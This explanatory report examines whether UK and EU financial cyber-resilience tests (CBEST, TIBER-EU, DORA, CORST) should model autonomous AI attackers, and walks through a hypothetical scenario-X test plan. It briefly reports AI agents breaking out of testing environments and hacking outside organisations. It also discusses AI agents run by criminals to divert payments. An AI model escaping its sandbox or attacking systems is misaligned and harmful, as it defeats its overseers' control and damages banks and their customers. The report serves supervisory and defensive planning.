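# Should financial cyber-resilience tests include autonomous AI attackers?

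## What resilience tests are and what counts as an autonomous AI attacker

A cyber-resilience test assesses how well a financial firm, or a group of firms, would cope with a cyber-attack or a similar failure of its computer systems. Regulators in the UK and the EU use these tests to supervise banks, insurers and market infrastructures (the payment, clearing and settlement systems that connect firms to one another). The attackers in these exercises usually represent people, such as criminal gangs, hostile states or dishonest employees. During 2026, the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier AI, became good enough at hacking that regulators began to revise the tests. The Bank of England plans to include a frontier-AI scenario in its 2027 stress test and is also updating CBEST, its framework for simulated attacks on individual firms, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans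 frontier AI stress test* (2026). The two exercises differ in that no one carries out an attack in a stress test.

### Services, tolerances and plausible scenarios

The Prudential Regulation Authority, a part of the Bank of England, defines operational resilience as the ability of a firm, or the whole financial sector, to prevent disruptions, cope with those that happen anyway, restore services and learn from what happened. The definition appears in *Operational resilience*, its statement of what it expects from the banks and insurers it supervises. The authority assumes that disruptions will sometimes stop firms from providing their services, so resilience involves more than keeping attackers out.

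A bank's outgoing payments, such as the salaries, rents and house deposits its customers send, are an "important business service". They qualify because identifiable people outside the bank rely on them and their failure could endanger the bank or, if the bank is large enough, the UK's financial stability. The EU counterpart is a "critical or important function". The bank has to map everything the service needs, including staff, software, buildings, data and outside suppliers such as cloud companies. It remains responsible for the service even when a supplier causes the failure.

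The bank then sets an impact tolerance, the most disruption it can accept, for each important business service. The tolerance always includes a time limit, and the authority's examples are 24 hours or the end of the day. A firm can add a second measure, such as a minimum share of normal payment volume. Suppose this bank decides that payments must be running again by the end of the day. If payments go out but the bank cannot trust the account data behind them, the service is still outside its tolerance. The authority accepts that suspending a service can do less harm than continuing it in that state.

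The authority tells firms to ignore the cause and probability of a disruption when they set a tolerance. A buyer whose deposit fails to arrive may lose the house whether a flood, a botched software update or an AI agent stopped the payment. AI attackers are therefore no reason for the bank to change its end-of-day limit, though they can affect whether the bank is able to meet it.

Firms must be able to stay within their tolerances in "severe but plausible" scenarios, and market infrastructures in "extreme but plausible" ones. The authority attaches no probability to "plausible". Firms choose their own scenarios, and the authority suggests that they consider past incidents and near misses, including those in other sectors and countries. They can make a scenario more severe by removing more of the resources a service needs or removing them for longer. But the authority does not expect every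 firm to keep its services going if, for instance, power or telecommunications fail.

Much of the disagreement about AI attackers is over what "plausible" means. If a scenario is plausible only when something like it has happened, AI attackers will enter the tests slowly, as incidents are documented. If it is plausible once somebody has the means to carry it out, laboratory evidence can be enough. The Bank of England leaned towards the second reading in its July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, where it wrote that frontier AI "may move the bar" by making faster, larger and more correlated disruption more credible.

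### Four kinds of exercise

| Exercise | Who runs it | What it measures | Does anyone break in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's own scenario testing | The firm | Whether the firm can keep or restore a service within its impact tolerance | No |
| Live test | The firm, under a regulator's oversight, with hired testers | Whether an attacker could reach the systems behind a service, and how well the firm detects and responds | Yes, under controls |
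| Sector-wide stress test | In the UK, the Bank of England | What a disruption would do to the financial system, and how firms could soften it | No |
| Crisis simulation | Authorities and industry together | How well firms and authorities respond and coordinate as events unfold | No |

A firm's own scenario test can be a discussion on paper, a simulation or a trial on working systems, such as switching payments to a backup site. The Prudential Regulation Authority wants firms to focus on response and recovery, without risking disruption from the test itself. The bank in the example might assume that its payment platform locks up at nine in the morning, then work out whether staff could restore it from backups by the end of the day. How the attacker got in hardly matters, so an AI attacker changes this exercise only if it changes the damage, for example by corrupting the backups too or taking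 down a key supplier the same morning.

Of these exercises, only a live test, or threat-led penetration test, involves a real intrusion. UK regulators have run live tests under CBEST since 2014. The EU has a common framework, TIBER-EU, and a law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), that makes them compulsory for selected firms. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* describes each party's role. An outside company, the threat intelligence provider, studies the firm as a target and writes threat scenarios that describe the attacker, their aim and their methods. A second company supplies the red team, the testers who carry out the scenarios. Only a small control group inside the firm knows about the test, so the firm's defenders react as they would to a real intruder.

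"Including an AI attacker" in a live test could mean several things. Human testers could copy the methods that intelligence reports attribute to criminals who use AI. They could use AI tools themselves to work faster. Or they could release an AI agent into the firm's network and let it choose its own steps. An agent would give the most direct evidence of what an autonomous attacker could do to that firm. It would also be the hardest to keep safe, since the red team has to agree risk controls with the firm and the agent would be acting on systems that handle real customers' money. Even a live test that found a way into the payment system would not normally show whether the firm could recover by the end of the day, because testers would not usually shut payments down to time the recovery.

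Unlike live tests, sector-wide stress tests assume the damage has already been done. The Bank of England is better known for its financial stress tests, which check whether banks, insurers and clearing houses could withstand events such as a financial crisis (*Stress testing*). Its operational counterpart is the voluntary *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*, in which firms model the effects of a hypothetical disruption, supply data and discuss their responses in workshops. The 2022 scenario was corrupted data in a UK retail payments scheme. One finding was that banks should plan to reduce the harm, for example by giving customers credit, as well as look for another way to deliver the payment.

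That finding holds no matter who corrupted the data. The people who write a stress scenario decide in advance that the attack succeeds, so they represent an AI attacker through assumptions about how many firms fail at once, whether those firms share a supplier, and how quickly one failure follows another. The exercise can test whether the sector would survive those failures, but not whether an AI system could cause them.

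Crisis simulations add time pressure. The UK series, SIMEX, brings together firms, the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct and markets. The organisers can choose any cause of disruption, and for 2018 they chose a prolonged and broad cyber-attack (Bank of England, *Sector Simulation Exercise*, 2019). Twenty-nine of the most important firms and infrastructures responded in real time, then wrote up how they would handle a long outage at a globally important bank. One weakness was that they differed widely in their readiness to suspend services, which could have knock-on effects (FIN, *BoE reports on 2018 cyber simulation exercise*, 2019). The 2022 exercise lasted two days and involved 50 firms (Bank of England, *SIMEX 22*, 2022), and in 2024 participants rehearsed a total shutdown and restart of the sector (Bank of England, *SIMEX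 24*, 2024).

In a simulation, an AI attacker would cause more incidents, closer together, leaving participants less time to decide whether to disconnect an affected bank. Business Quarter reported that the UK authorities have scheduled a similar exercise for December 2026, on how they would coordinate their responses to concurrent incidents involving frontier AI.

### The stages of an intrusion

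An attacker who wants to steal or stop a bank's payments usually starts far from the payment system, with reconnaissance. This means collecting whatever is visible from outside, such as the names and roles of staff, the software the bank exposes to the internet and the suppliers that connect to its network. They then enter the bank's systems, perhaps through a deceptive email that captures an employee's password or a flaw the bank has not yet patched.

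An ordinary employee's account cannot do much, so the attacker next tries to gain an administrator's privileges, such as the power to read other people's files, create accounts or switch off security software. The attacker uses these privileges to move between systems, from an office laptop to a server and on towards the machines that handle payments. The last stage is carrying out the objective, which may be to send fraudulent payments, alter records, or encrypt the systems and demand a ransom.

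Real attackers go back and forth between these stages, and some, such as dishonest employees, skip the early ones because they are already inside the network. The Bank of England has found it valuable to start some live tests from an insider's position, or from a compromised supplier, because defences may be weaker inside a network than at its edge.

Defenders have a chance to notice an attack at each stage, and time to act between stages. AI could therefore matter without inventing any new technique, for example by moving through familiar stages faster than a security team can react. The stages also help in judging claims about what AI can do. A model that excels at finding software flaws helps mainly with first entry and with gaining privileges. To get from there to the payment system, an attacker has to plan, recover from mistakes and stay undetected throughout.

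### Degrees of autonomy

In an AI-assisted attack, people make the main decisions and AI speeds up parts of the work. An example is a fraudster who has a chatbot write the deceptive email and does everything else by hand.

AI can also carry out most of the steps while a person directs it. The person picks the bank, reads what the AI finds, and tells it which system to attack next.

At a higher level of autonomy, a person only sets the goal, such as stopping a particular bank's payments. The AI system decides how to carry out each stage of the attack and changes its approach when something fails.

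Finally, an AI system may attack with no malicious human behind it. AI developers have reported several incidents in which agents broke out of testing environments and hacked outside organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*. OpenAI called one of them, involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, a "warning shot". Such an attacker is hard to fit into a threat scenario, because the threat intelligence provider is supposed to describe who would target the firm and why.

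An autonomous AI attacker is an AI system that carries an intrusion through several stages, choosing its own steps, with little or no human direction. This includes an AI that pursues a human-set goal on its own and an AI with no malicious human behind it. It does not include an AI that waits for a person to choose each next step, however much of the work the AI does. In practice, investigators will often struggle to tell whether an attacker was autonomous, because they find traces of what it did but seldom see its instructions.

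Autonomy is also different from skill. A fully autonomous agent might be clumsy, easy to catch and far less dangerous to a well-run bank than an expert team with AI assistance. Uplift is how much better, faster or more cheaply an attacker can work with AI than without it, and AI can provide a lot of it with a human in charge throughout. Autonomy mostly increases the number of attacks, because one person can run many at the same time if they don't need a skilled person's attention from start to finish.

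### Three positions on testing

Regulators and firms that accept all of these definitions can still disagree about what to do. There are three main positions:

- Regulators should give autonomous AI attackers a scenario of their own, because existing scenarios, built around human attackers, leave part of the danger untested.
- Regulators should keep scenarios tied to attacks already seen, because firms learn most from rehearsing against what real attackers demonstrably do.
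- Regulators should change how they run every test, with faster attacks and more simultaneous failures, because AI alters the speed and scale of familiar attacks more than their nature.

The positions first differ on uplift, or how much AI adds to an attacker's capabilities. In May 2026 the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury said jointly that frontier models already exceed what a skilled practitioner could achieve in cyber security, at higher speed, greater scale and lower cost. *When machines attack* (Yong, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements paper, likewise describes models that autonomously find critical vulnerabilities and conduct increasingly complex multi-step operations. The Bank of England was more guarded in July. It reported that the latest models could carry out multi-stage attacks with little human input on test networks with no active defenders. Those results are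 weak evidence of how the models would perform against a bank with a security team on watch.

Anyone who wants test scenarios to be based on attacks already seen needs to know what attackers have done with AI and how much of it they left to the AI. If autonomous intrusions are now well documented, that requirement no longer excludes them.

The last disagreement is over whether an AI attacker would expose weaknesses that current scenarios miss, because a separate scenario is worth its cost only if it would. UK Finance (2026), the banking industry's trade body, says that the underlying risks are not new and that AI is shrinking the time firms have to manage them. If that is right, a bank could learn most of what it needs by running its current scenarios faster and at several points at once.

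## How attackers are chosen for live tests under CBEST, TIBER-EU and DORA

For each live test in the UK or the EU, a threat intelligence provider writes new scenarios for the firm being tested. No regulator there keeps a list of attackers for these tests. A test therefore includes an AI attacker only if the provider proposes one and both the firm and its regulator accept it. The UK and EU rules differ on what a provider may propose.

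### How CBEST arrives at an attacker

The regulator picks a firm for a CBEST test as part of its normal supervision or because the firm has had an incident. A firm can also ask for a test. The process usually starts with a letter to the firm. Under the Bank of England's guide for participants, the firm then has 40 working days to contact its supervisors. The guide sets no fixed interval between tests.

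The regulator proposes which important business services to test. The firm's control group, the few senior people who know about the test, proposes the systems behind each service and gives its reasons. The regulator and the control group then agree on the "compromise actions", the harm that testers will try to show they could do to each system, such as reading confidential data, altering it, or making the system unavailable. For a bank's outgoing payments, testers might try to show that they could change the account number on a payment before it leaves the bank.

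The regulator and the firm settle the services, the systems and the harms before anyone mentions an attacker. The threat intelligence provider then has to find attackers who would plausibly want to cause those harms.

The provider needs accreditation from the Bank and spends about ten weeks on this phase. The firm helps by giving it an overview of the firm's systems, its own threat assessment and details of recent attacks. The provider cannot break the law to get such information or spend months collecting it, as real attackers might.

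The provider writes two reports. The Targeting Report describes the firm as an attacker would see it, including weak points in its technology, useful information about its staff and documents that have leaked by accident. The provider avoids direct contact with the firm's systems as far as it can, so that the security team does not notice. In the Threat Intelligence Report, the provider scores the threats to the firm, profiles the highest-scoring attackers and writes a stage-by-stage scenario for each. If the Targeting Report identified an insecure server, the attacker in the scenario can break in through it.

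The provider has to base its fictional scenarios on real attacks. The Bank wants providers to focus on "what is probable rather than theoretically possible". Each profile needs supporting evidence and must describe an attacker the firm could reasonably expect to face.

Under this rule, the attack need not have hit this firm before, and the Bank recognises that a provider may find evidence only of a more general threat that applies to the service. A provider that could document criminals using autonomous agents against retailers might well argue that banks should prepare for the same thing. A laboratory result would be weaker evidence, because it can show that an AI system can break into a network, but not that anyone intends to use that system against a bank.

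The evidence also helps testers justify their plan and, after the test, helps the firm's security staff argue for funding for repairs. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* reports that CBEST tests keep finding gaps in basic defences, so familiar attack methods are still worth testing.

The provider should always analyse and discuss malicious insiders and attacks through suppliers, but the firm does not have to test both. An insider might act alone or work for somebody outside. The control group and the testers agree on the insider's type of account and knowledge of the business. They may use a real employee's profile and a working laptop, because a newly created test account could reveal the test.

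The regulator receives both reports at least a week before a three-hour validation workshop. At the workshop, the provider presents its attackers, the regulator comments, and the red team presents a draft plan that links each scenario to the services and compromise actions. The reports become final only after the provider has addressed the regulator's comments. The regulator could therefore delay an AI scenario at this point, or press for one.

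Testing then takes about 14 weeks, or longer if the agreed scope needs it. The Bank says the whole project takes 9 to 12 months on average. An AI agent that looked advanced when the provider wrote the scenario could be ordinary by the end of the test. The Bank partly allows for this by keeping the provider involved throughout. If new intelligence arrives, the provider updates its reports, and the testers discuss any change to the scenarios with the control group and, where necessary, the regulator.

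CBEST may not be able to accommodate physical attacks or attempts to overwhelm a service with traffic, and the law or ethics may rule out other scenarios. In a destructive attack, the control group can let testers continue until they are able to do the damage, then have them stop. An AI attacker trying to shut down a bank's payments would have to stop at the same point. The Bank of England suggests that firms explore what would happen next outside CBEST.

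### Flags and leg-ups

A flag is a specific target that testers try to reach to show that an attacker could have done the harm. In CBEST, flags come from the attackers' goals in the scenarios. On a payment platform, a flag might be creating a one-pound payment to an account that the control group owns. Reaching it would show that the testers could have sent a much larger sum to a stranger.

A leg-up is help the firm gives to testers who are stuck or running out of time. If a red team has spent a month failing to get into a bank, for example, the control group could give the team an ordinary employee's account, so the rest of the test can show what an intruder could do from there. The Bank of England also calls this "de-chaining", because it breaks the chain of steps from first entry to final goal. The regulator must agree to a leg-up, and the testers must record it in their report.

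Testers get leg-ups because they work under limits that criminals ignore. If testers spent 14 weeks failing to get past a firm's outer defences, the firm would learn little about the defences behind them, which a patient attacker might reach after a year. Under the EU's framework, a leg-up should not take testers straight to a flag or switch off the firm's security controls.

Giving the testers help changes what a result means. If they reach the payment platform after receiving an employee's account, they have shown that the bank's internal defences are weak, but not that they could have got in unaided. Anyone judging how autonomous an AI attacker is would need to distinguish between these two findings.

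### TIBER-EU and scenario-X

TIBER-EU follows much the same sequence. The *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), from the European Central Bank (ECB), is a common method that national authorities can choose to adopt. It is also a handbook for the live tests that DORA requires. The firm chooses which critical or important functions to test, its board approves the choice and the authority checks it. The ECB suggests testing ten functions at most. For each system in scope, the firm sets at least one flag.

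The ECB strongly recommends, but does not require, that a country begin with a "generic threat landscape" report on the attackers who target its financial sector, their methods and common weaknesses. The authority, an industry group or an outside company can write the report, and they should update it as new attackers appear. It is the closest either system has to a shared list of attackers. If a national report included autonomous AI attackers, every provider working in that country would have reason to consider them.

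The threat intelligence provider then spends four to six weeks studying the firm and drawing up a long list of possible scenarios. These should feature different attackers and techniques and together cover every function in scope. The provider presents them at a meeting with the authority's test manager, the red team and the control team (the EU name for the control group). The head of the control team selects at least three scenarios.

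That person weighs the provider's recommendation, the test manager's views, the firm's size and risks, and what earlier tests covered. The testers' opinion on whether they can carry out a scenario also counts, and could be decisive for an AI attacker. A red team with no experience of running AI agents safely might reasonably call the scenario unfeasible, even if good intelligence supports it.

The scenarios must include at least one loss of availability, one loss of integrity and one loss of confidentiality. For a bank, these could be a payment system outage, altered account balances and stolen customer records. A single scenario can involve more than one of these losses.

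The ECB's evidence rule closely resembles the Bank of England's. Scenarios should draw on real attacks and focus on what is realistic. But the ECB also describes scenario-writing as a creative process in which testers should combine several attackers' techniques rather than just copy past incidents. The provider can choose a "generic class" of attacker, such as ransomware gangs, instead of naming a particular group.

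The larger difference is that a test may include one optional scenario, called scenario-X. It may depart from known threats and use techniques that nobody has yet seen but that the provider expects in future. It may also be a scenario that threat intelligence did not suggest but that matters to the firm for another reason.

A firm that starts without a scenario-X can still convert one of its scenarios into one during testing, if the control team, the testers and the test manager agree. For example, if researchers report a new kind of AI attack in the fifth week, the firm could turn one of its remaining scenarios into an attack of that kind instead of waiting for its next test.

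### What the law requires

DORA is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022). Article 26 requires selected firms to carry out a live threat-led penetration test (TLPT) at least every three years, covering several or all of their critical or important functions. The authority can ask a particular firm to test more or less often (Springlex, *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT*, 2022). Article 27 sets standards for the testers.

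Most of the detail is in a second law, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025). It applies by default to these firms:

- banks that authorities have identified as systemically important, globally or nationally, and banks that belong to their groups;
- payment institutions that handled more than €150 billion of transactions in each of the previous two years;
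- electronic money institutions that passed the same threshold, or had more than €40 billion of electronic money outstanding, in each of those years;
- central counterparties, central securities depositories and the largest electronic trading venues;
- insurers that pass a series of size tests, the first of which is more than €1.5 billion in gross written premiums.

The authority can excuse a firm on this list if its importance and technological risks do not justify a test. It can also require a firm that is not on the list to run one.

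The threat intelligence provider always comes from outside the firm, and the testers usually do too. An external red team needs a manager with at least five years' experience, at least two other testers with two years each, and five references from earlier work. A firm can use its own staff as testers if the authority approves, but it must bring in an external team for every third test. A team that mixes internal and external testers counts as internal. The ECB notes that the largest banks, those classed as "significant", must always use external testers.

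Under the regulation, the red team's active testing lasts at least 12 weeks. During that time, the red team reports to the control team and the authority at least once a week. It can run the scenarios one after another or at the same time.

Scenario-X has a solid legal basis, although the regulation does not use the name. Article 10(4) of the European Commission's text allows at most one of the selected scenarios to be "non-threat-led". That scenario can use a "forward-looking and potentially fictive threat" with high predictive value, given how threats to the firm are likely to develop. A firm that chooses an AI attacker is therefore using an option in the law and need not rely on the ECB's guidance.

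The regulation is less clear about how many other scenarios the firm needs. It requires at least three scenarios and allows one to be non-threat-led, which suggests that two threat-led scenarios and a scenario-X would be enough. The ECB reads it that way. But an annex requires at least three scenarios based on the attackers who pose the most severe threats, and lists the non-threat-led one separately. A cautious firm would therefore add scenario-X as a fourth scenario.

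### A worked example: a payments bank tests an AI attacker

A hypothetical payments bank in an EU country is large enough for its authority to require live tests. Two of its critical functions are in scope: sending customers' payments and keeping their account records. The threat intelligence provider's long list includes a ransomware gang that would lock the payment platform, a state-backed group that would send fraudulent payments, and an employee who would sell customer data. The bank selects all three, which together cover availability, integrity and confidentiality. It then adds an autonomous AI attacker as scenario-X.

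The provider first has to explain why the test should include this attacker. It might argue that AI agents can already carry out much of an intrusion on test networks, so criminals with little skill may soon attempt attacks that previously required experts. It does not have to find a group that has already attacked a bank this way.

The red team then writes a test plan, which the control team and the authority must approve. The table below lists the main items that the regulation requires, alongside what this bank's plan could contain.

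| Required item | The payments bank's scenario-X |
|---|---|
| Simulated attacker | A small criminal group with little hacking skill and access to a frontier AI agent |
| Intent, motivation and goals | Money. The group tells the agent to divert outgoing payments to accounts it controls, then gives no further directions |
| Target function and systems | Outgoing payments, through the payment platform and the system that manages staff logins |
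| Aspects of security at stake | Integrity, because the agent would alter payments, and authenticity, because the payments would seem to come from staff |
| Flags | Obtain an administrator's account; create a one-euro payment to an account the control team owns; get that payment released |
| Expected attack path | In through a supplier's remote-access account, on to an employee's laptop, then to an administrator's account and the payment platform |
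| Leg-ups and their deadlines | An ordinary employee's account if the agent is not inside by the end of week 3; a plan of the internal network if it has not found the payment platform by the end of week 7 |
| Permitted and forbidden techniques | Permitted: deceptive emails, stolen passwords and unpatched software flaws. Forbidden: threats, bribes, changes to real customers' payments and any system outside the scope |
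| Schedule | Weeks 1 to 4 for getting in, weeks 5 to 9 for moving through the network, weeks 10 to 12 for reaching the flags and getting out |
| Risk controls | An off-switch, technical blocks around systems outside the scope, a log of every command, and a human tester who approves each action on the payment platform |

The plan must also cover communication between the parties, any peculiarities of the bank's systems and any other resources the testers need. A plan in the form the regulation prescribes would still leave out much of what matters about an AI attacker.

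The regulation does not require the plan to state which AI model the attacker uses, what tools it has, how much computing power the group can afford or how many copies of the agent it runs. One agent working through a list of passwords is a very different opponent from two hundred agents trying separate ways in. The plan also does not have to state whether the red team will release a real agent or imitate one by hand. Human testers could follow the same route as an agent, but they would use their own judgement and could not try two hundred routes at once. The bank would need to settle these details before the test so that people could tell afterwards what kind of attacker it had withstood.

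If a real agent's model runs on an outside company's computers, whatever the agent reads inside the bank may pass through them. The control team already has to assess the risk of giving testers access to sensitive information, and it would have to extend that assessment to the model's provider.

Suppose the red team uses a real agent, which fails to get in, receives the employee's account at the end of week 3, and creates the one-euro payment in week 5. The bank then has good evidence that this agent could reach its payment platform from an ordinary account, but no evidence that the criminal group could have obtained such an account or that the agent would have carried out the whole attack by itself.

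### Where the rules fit AI attackers and where they strain

The CBEST guide, the TIBER-EU framework and the delegated regulation do not mention AI. Anyone who wants an AI attacker in a live test has to fit it into categories written with people in mind.

The easiest case is a known group that uses AI to help with its attacks. The provider profiles the group as usual and treats AI as one of its techniques. CBEST and TIBER-EU can both accommodate this once there is credible evidence that the group uses AI this way, and an EU firm does not need to use its scenario-X to test it.

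An autonomous agent that pursues a goal set by a criminal is harder to justify as a test attacker. The criminal gives it a clear motive, but evidence of the threat is difficult to provide. An EU firm can avoid this problem by using scenario-X, as the payments bank did. CBEST has no equivalent, so a provider in the UK would need evidence of real attackers who use such agents, or who could reasonably be expected to use them against the firm. The amount of evidence needed depends largely on what the regulator accepts at the validation workshop.

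An AI system could also attack with no malicious human behind it, for example if an agent breaks out of a testing environment. Scenario-X relaxes the evidence requirement but still requires a motive, because the European Commission's regulation says the test plan must give a simulated attacker, with intent, motivation and goals, for every scenario. A red team could perhaps describe the agent's motive as finishing a task that requires something held in the bank's systems, but it is uncertain whether an authority would approve that.

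The rules on insiders and suppliers may offer a way around the problem. Suppose a bank's software supplier runs an AI agent with legitimate access to the bank's network. Testers could start with that agent's account and permissions, and present the scenario as an attack through a supplier, which CBEST providers have to consider anyway. They wouldn't have to decide what the agent's goal was. The test would show what a hijacked or malfunctioning agent could reach, though not how likely the agent was to go wrong.

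The safety rules would also constrain an AI attacker. The red team has to describe its expected attack path in advance. The ECB lets testers improvise when they meet an obstacle, so an agent could take an unexpected route to an agreed flag. But any change to the flags or target systems needs approval, and testers are supposed to proceed stage by stage and consult the control team and the test manager at every critical point. An agent that stops and waits for permission loses some of its autonomy and much of its speed. If speed is what makes AI attackers dangerous, the test could understate the danger.

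These restrictions would be hard to give up, since the regulation forbids testers from making uncontrolled changes or deliberately interrupting a critical function. A bank could reduce the conflict by using the agent after the secret part of the test, when the defenders learn what happened and work with the testers. The regulation allows them to try alternative scenarios on live systems at that stage, and the bank could watch the agent closely and stop it at once. But the defenders would be expecting the agent, so the bank would learn little about whether they would have noticed a real attack.

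A firm gets one scenario-X per test and might test only once every three years. A bank that uses its scenario-X on another future threat in 2027 might not face an AI attacker until 2030. That would change if attacks by autonomous agents became well documented, because providers could then propose them as ordinary scenarios. DORA, in Springlex's copy, defines live tests as imitating "real-life" attackers, which would include AI attackers known to have carried out attacks.

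The UK's tests may change sooner. In 2026 UK Finance wrote that the Bank of England was considering AI scenarios for CBEST and for STAR-FS, a similar framework with less involvement from regulators. The scenarios would focus on disruption at several firms at once and on shorter times to respond.

The Bank of England's online CBEST guide is the 2024 edition. A revised edition could add a version of scenario-X, or keep the present evidence rule and specify what evidence about AI attackers will satisfy it. Neither change would let CBEST reproduce disruption at several firms at once, because each test examines only one firm.

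## How sector-wide stress scenarios are chosen, and the AI scenario planned for 2027

The Bank of England studies disruption at several firms at once through CORST, its sector-wide stress test. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which looks for risks to the UK financial system as a whole, decides what the tests should cover, and no threat intelligence provider writes the scenarios. The FPC doesn't have to show that anyone is likely to attack a particular bank, so it can include AI in CORST more easily than a provider can include it in CBEST.

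### Who decides, and what the tests are for

The FPC includes senior Bank officials, the chief executive of the FCA and several outside members. A Treasury official attends without a vote, as the Bank of England noted in December 2025.

For the 2022 test, the committee started with a service (retail payments) and a type of damage (corrupted data). It built on earlier industry work, according to FStech's *UK banks to face tougher BoE ‘cyber stress test’* (2021). It aimed the test at the firms most important to the payments chain, because the UK's financial stability depends on how quickly those firms can resume service.

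In July 2025 the FPC approved three objectives for future tests, which the Bank of England lists on its CORST page:

- to give strategic insight into the sector's vulnerabilities and the effects of disruption on financial stability;
- to test how well firms and the sector can respond and recover, and how far they can limit the harm to financial stability, individually and together;
- to help firms improve their approach to resilience and financial stability, including their own role in managing risks to the whole system.

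A test can meet all these objectives without establishing how an attacker got in. The FPC also wants the tests to cover more than payments and settlement. The Bank will invite all systemic firms in rotation and bring in institutions it does not regulate as observers and advisers. It could involve cloud companies or AI developers in these roles in 2027.

CORST is exploratory, so firms do not pass or fail. A pass mark would probably make the results less useful. Because firms supply their own data, a bank that could fail the test would have a reason to assume its backups work. It would also be hard to say which bank had failed the test if one stopped sending payments to protect itself and left another short of cash.

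The Bank loses little by making participation voluntary, because the Prudential Regulation Authority already expects banks to stay within their impact tolerances, and the Bank considers the findings relevant to firms that did not take part. But a firm with weak defences can decline, which could make the sector look stronger than it is.

### The 2022 test: corrupted payment records

In the 2022 scenario, an attacker helped by a malicious insider tried to redirect payments by changing payees' details at two firms at once, according to Financial Institutions News (2023). The Bank wanted to see whether firms could quickly identify the nature of the disruption, and how missing an impact tolerance could affect financial stability, according to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow. Corrupted data can be hard to spot because payments may still leave on time. For example, a tenant's bank might show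 the rent as paid when the money has gone to a thief's account.

The Bank found that banks should plan to reduce the harm to customers. It also told firms to prepare ways of rerouting payments and to coordinate with one another. A bank that suspends payments to contain the damage can cause trouble for every bank expecting money from it.

The 2022 test also led the FPC to update its tolerance for the financial system as a whole, which is separate from the tolerances that firms set for their own services. In March 2021 the committee had said that the system should be able to make payments by the end of the day they are due, but accepted that trying to recover by then could sometimes do more harm than missing the deadline. The Bank of England's *Thematic findings 2022 cyber stress test* reports that the test reinforced that view.

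Suppose a bank discovers at three in the afternoon that someone has altered some of its payee records, but it can't tell which. If it restarts payments at five, it meets the deadline but may send more money to the attacker. If it waits until morning, house purchases fall through. The choice would be harder if the attacker, whether or not it was an AI, could alter records faster than staff could check them.

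### The 2024 test: an attack on settlement

The 2024 test covered wholesale services, which financial firms use to pay and trade with one another. The Bank asked participants to model a cyber-attack on settlement, the step where money and securities change hands. Financial Institutions News' *BoE sets out thematic findings from 2024 Cyber Stress Test* describes three variations: a suspected attack, a confirmed attack and a longer attack. They differed in how much firms knew and how long the attack lasted, not in who carried it out.

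The suspected attack may be the most instructive of these for designing an AI scenario. A bank that disconnects from a settlement system on a false alarm delays its customers' trades needlessly, but if it waits for proof, it may let an intruder in. If an AI attacker moved quickly, firms would have less time to find out whether the attack was real before deciding whether to disconnect.

Participants in the 2024 test had mature scenario models and response capabilities, but they did not fully understand the FPC's tolerance or how an operational failure could become a financial crisis. A&O Shearman's *PRA thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (2025) reports that the models covered operational effects, financial effects and loss of confidence. The Bank published a method that firms can use to trace these effects themselves.

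Wholesale payments may also be hard to move to another provider because the services are complex and often custom-built, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 cyber stress test* (2025). Customers of a disrupted infrastructure therefore need their own plans for coping without it. The Bank wanted firms to understand what disconnecting from an infrastructure involves, so that they could keep any connections that carried an acceptable risk.

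### The ECB's 2024 test

The European Central Bank's test that year focused even less on the attacker's identity. In the scenario, every preventive measure failed and a cyber-attack severely damaged the databases behind each bank's core systems, according to Finextra's *ECB cyber security test reveals room for improvement*. The ECB tested 109 banks and required 28 of them to supply more information for an enhanced assessment. It found "room for improvement" in how banks would respond and recover.

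The ECB tested how well individual banks would cope. The Bank of England pays more attention to how firms affect one another, such as by cutting off a counterparty or failing to pay it. This matters for AI because an attack on many banks at once could exhaust help that each was counting on. Two banks might each have a sound recovery plan that relies on the same small team at a software supplier, and assessing each bank separately could easily miss this shared dependence.

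There is no clear sign yet that the ECB will add an AI scenario of its own. The November issue of the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) has a special feature on the "cyber-AI nexus", but this is a research article and does not commit the ECB to a test. If the ECB repeated its 2024 design with an AI attacker, banks would face much the same task as before, unless it also changed the damage caused by the attack.

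### The 2026 test: a cloud provider fails

The Bank of England launched its current test, CORST26, in April 2026. The scenario is defined by what fails (a cloud provider and other outside suppliers), not by who or what caused the failure. The Bank aligned the test with SIMEX 26, the latest in the UK's series of crisis simulations. Business Quarter reported that in October the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, through which the industry and authorities work together, simulated disruption at a global cloud provider. This was probably SIMEX 26.

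A smaller disruption of this kind happened the same month without an attacker. On 20 October a power failure in Google Cloud's London region disrupted Revolut, Lloyds, Halifax, Bank of Scotland and HSBC, according to YAC News' *FCA chief says Britain is unready for cyber and hybrid attacks* (2026). More than 40% of the cyber incidents that firms reported to the FCA in 2025 involved a third party.

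In July 2026 the Treasury designated four global cloud providers as "critical third parties", which lets regulators gather information from them and test their resilience. It later added five other suppliers, including Bloomberg.

The FCA and the Ministry of Defence have also tried a scenario in which several shared systems fail together. About 120 leaders from finance, government and defence had to respond to false satellite-navigation signals, damaged subsea cables and a cyber-attack on a cable landing station. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, said that many of the plans firms had made on their own failed. The FCA then asked firms to test whether a backup would still work if their competitors switched to the same provider at the same time. A frontier-AI scenario could test this too, because the number of simultaneous failures could make it severe even if none of them was new.

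The Bank plans to publish the findings of CORST26 in summer 2027. If the next test also starts in the spring, its designers will have to settle the AI scenario before those findings are public.

### What is planned for 2027

The Bank announced the frontier-AI scenario in its November 2026 *Financial Stability Report*. According to Business Quarter, CORST will examine how AI-related disruption could affect financial stability, and how firms and the wider sector respond and restore services. Earlier tests had much the same aims, so the main difference is the cause of the disruption.

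Before that, in December 2026, the authorities will rehearse their own response to simultaneous AI incidents. They might have to decide, for instance, who tells the public that two banks have stopped making payments, or which firm should get government specialists first. The exercise would test the authorities' readiness but reveal little about whether the banks could recover.

Both plans fit the advice that Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, gave as chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. He urged firms and technology providers to prepare for simultaneous disruption across firms or shared technology (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*).

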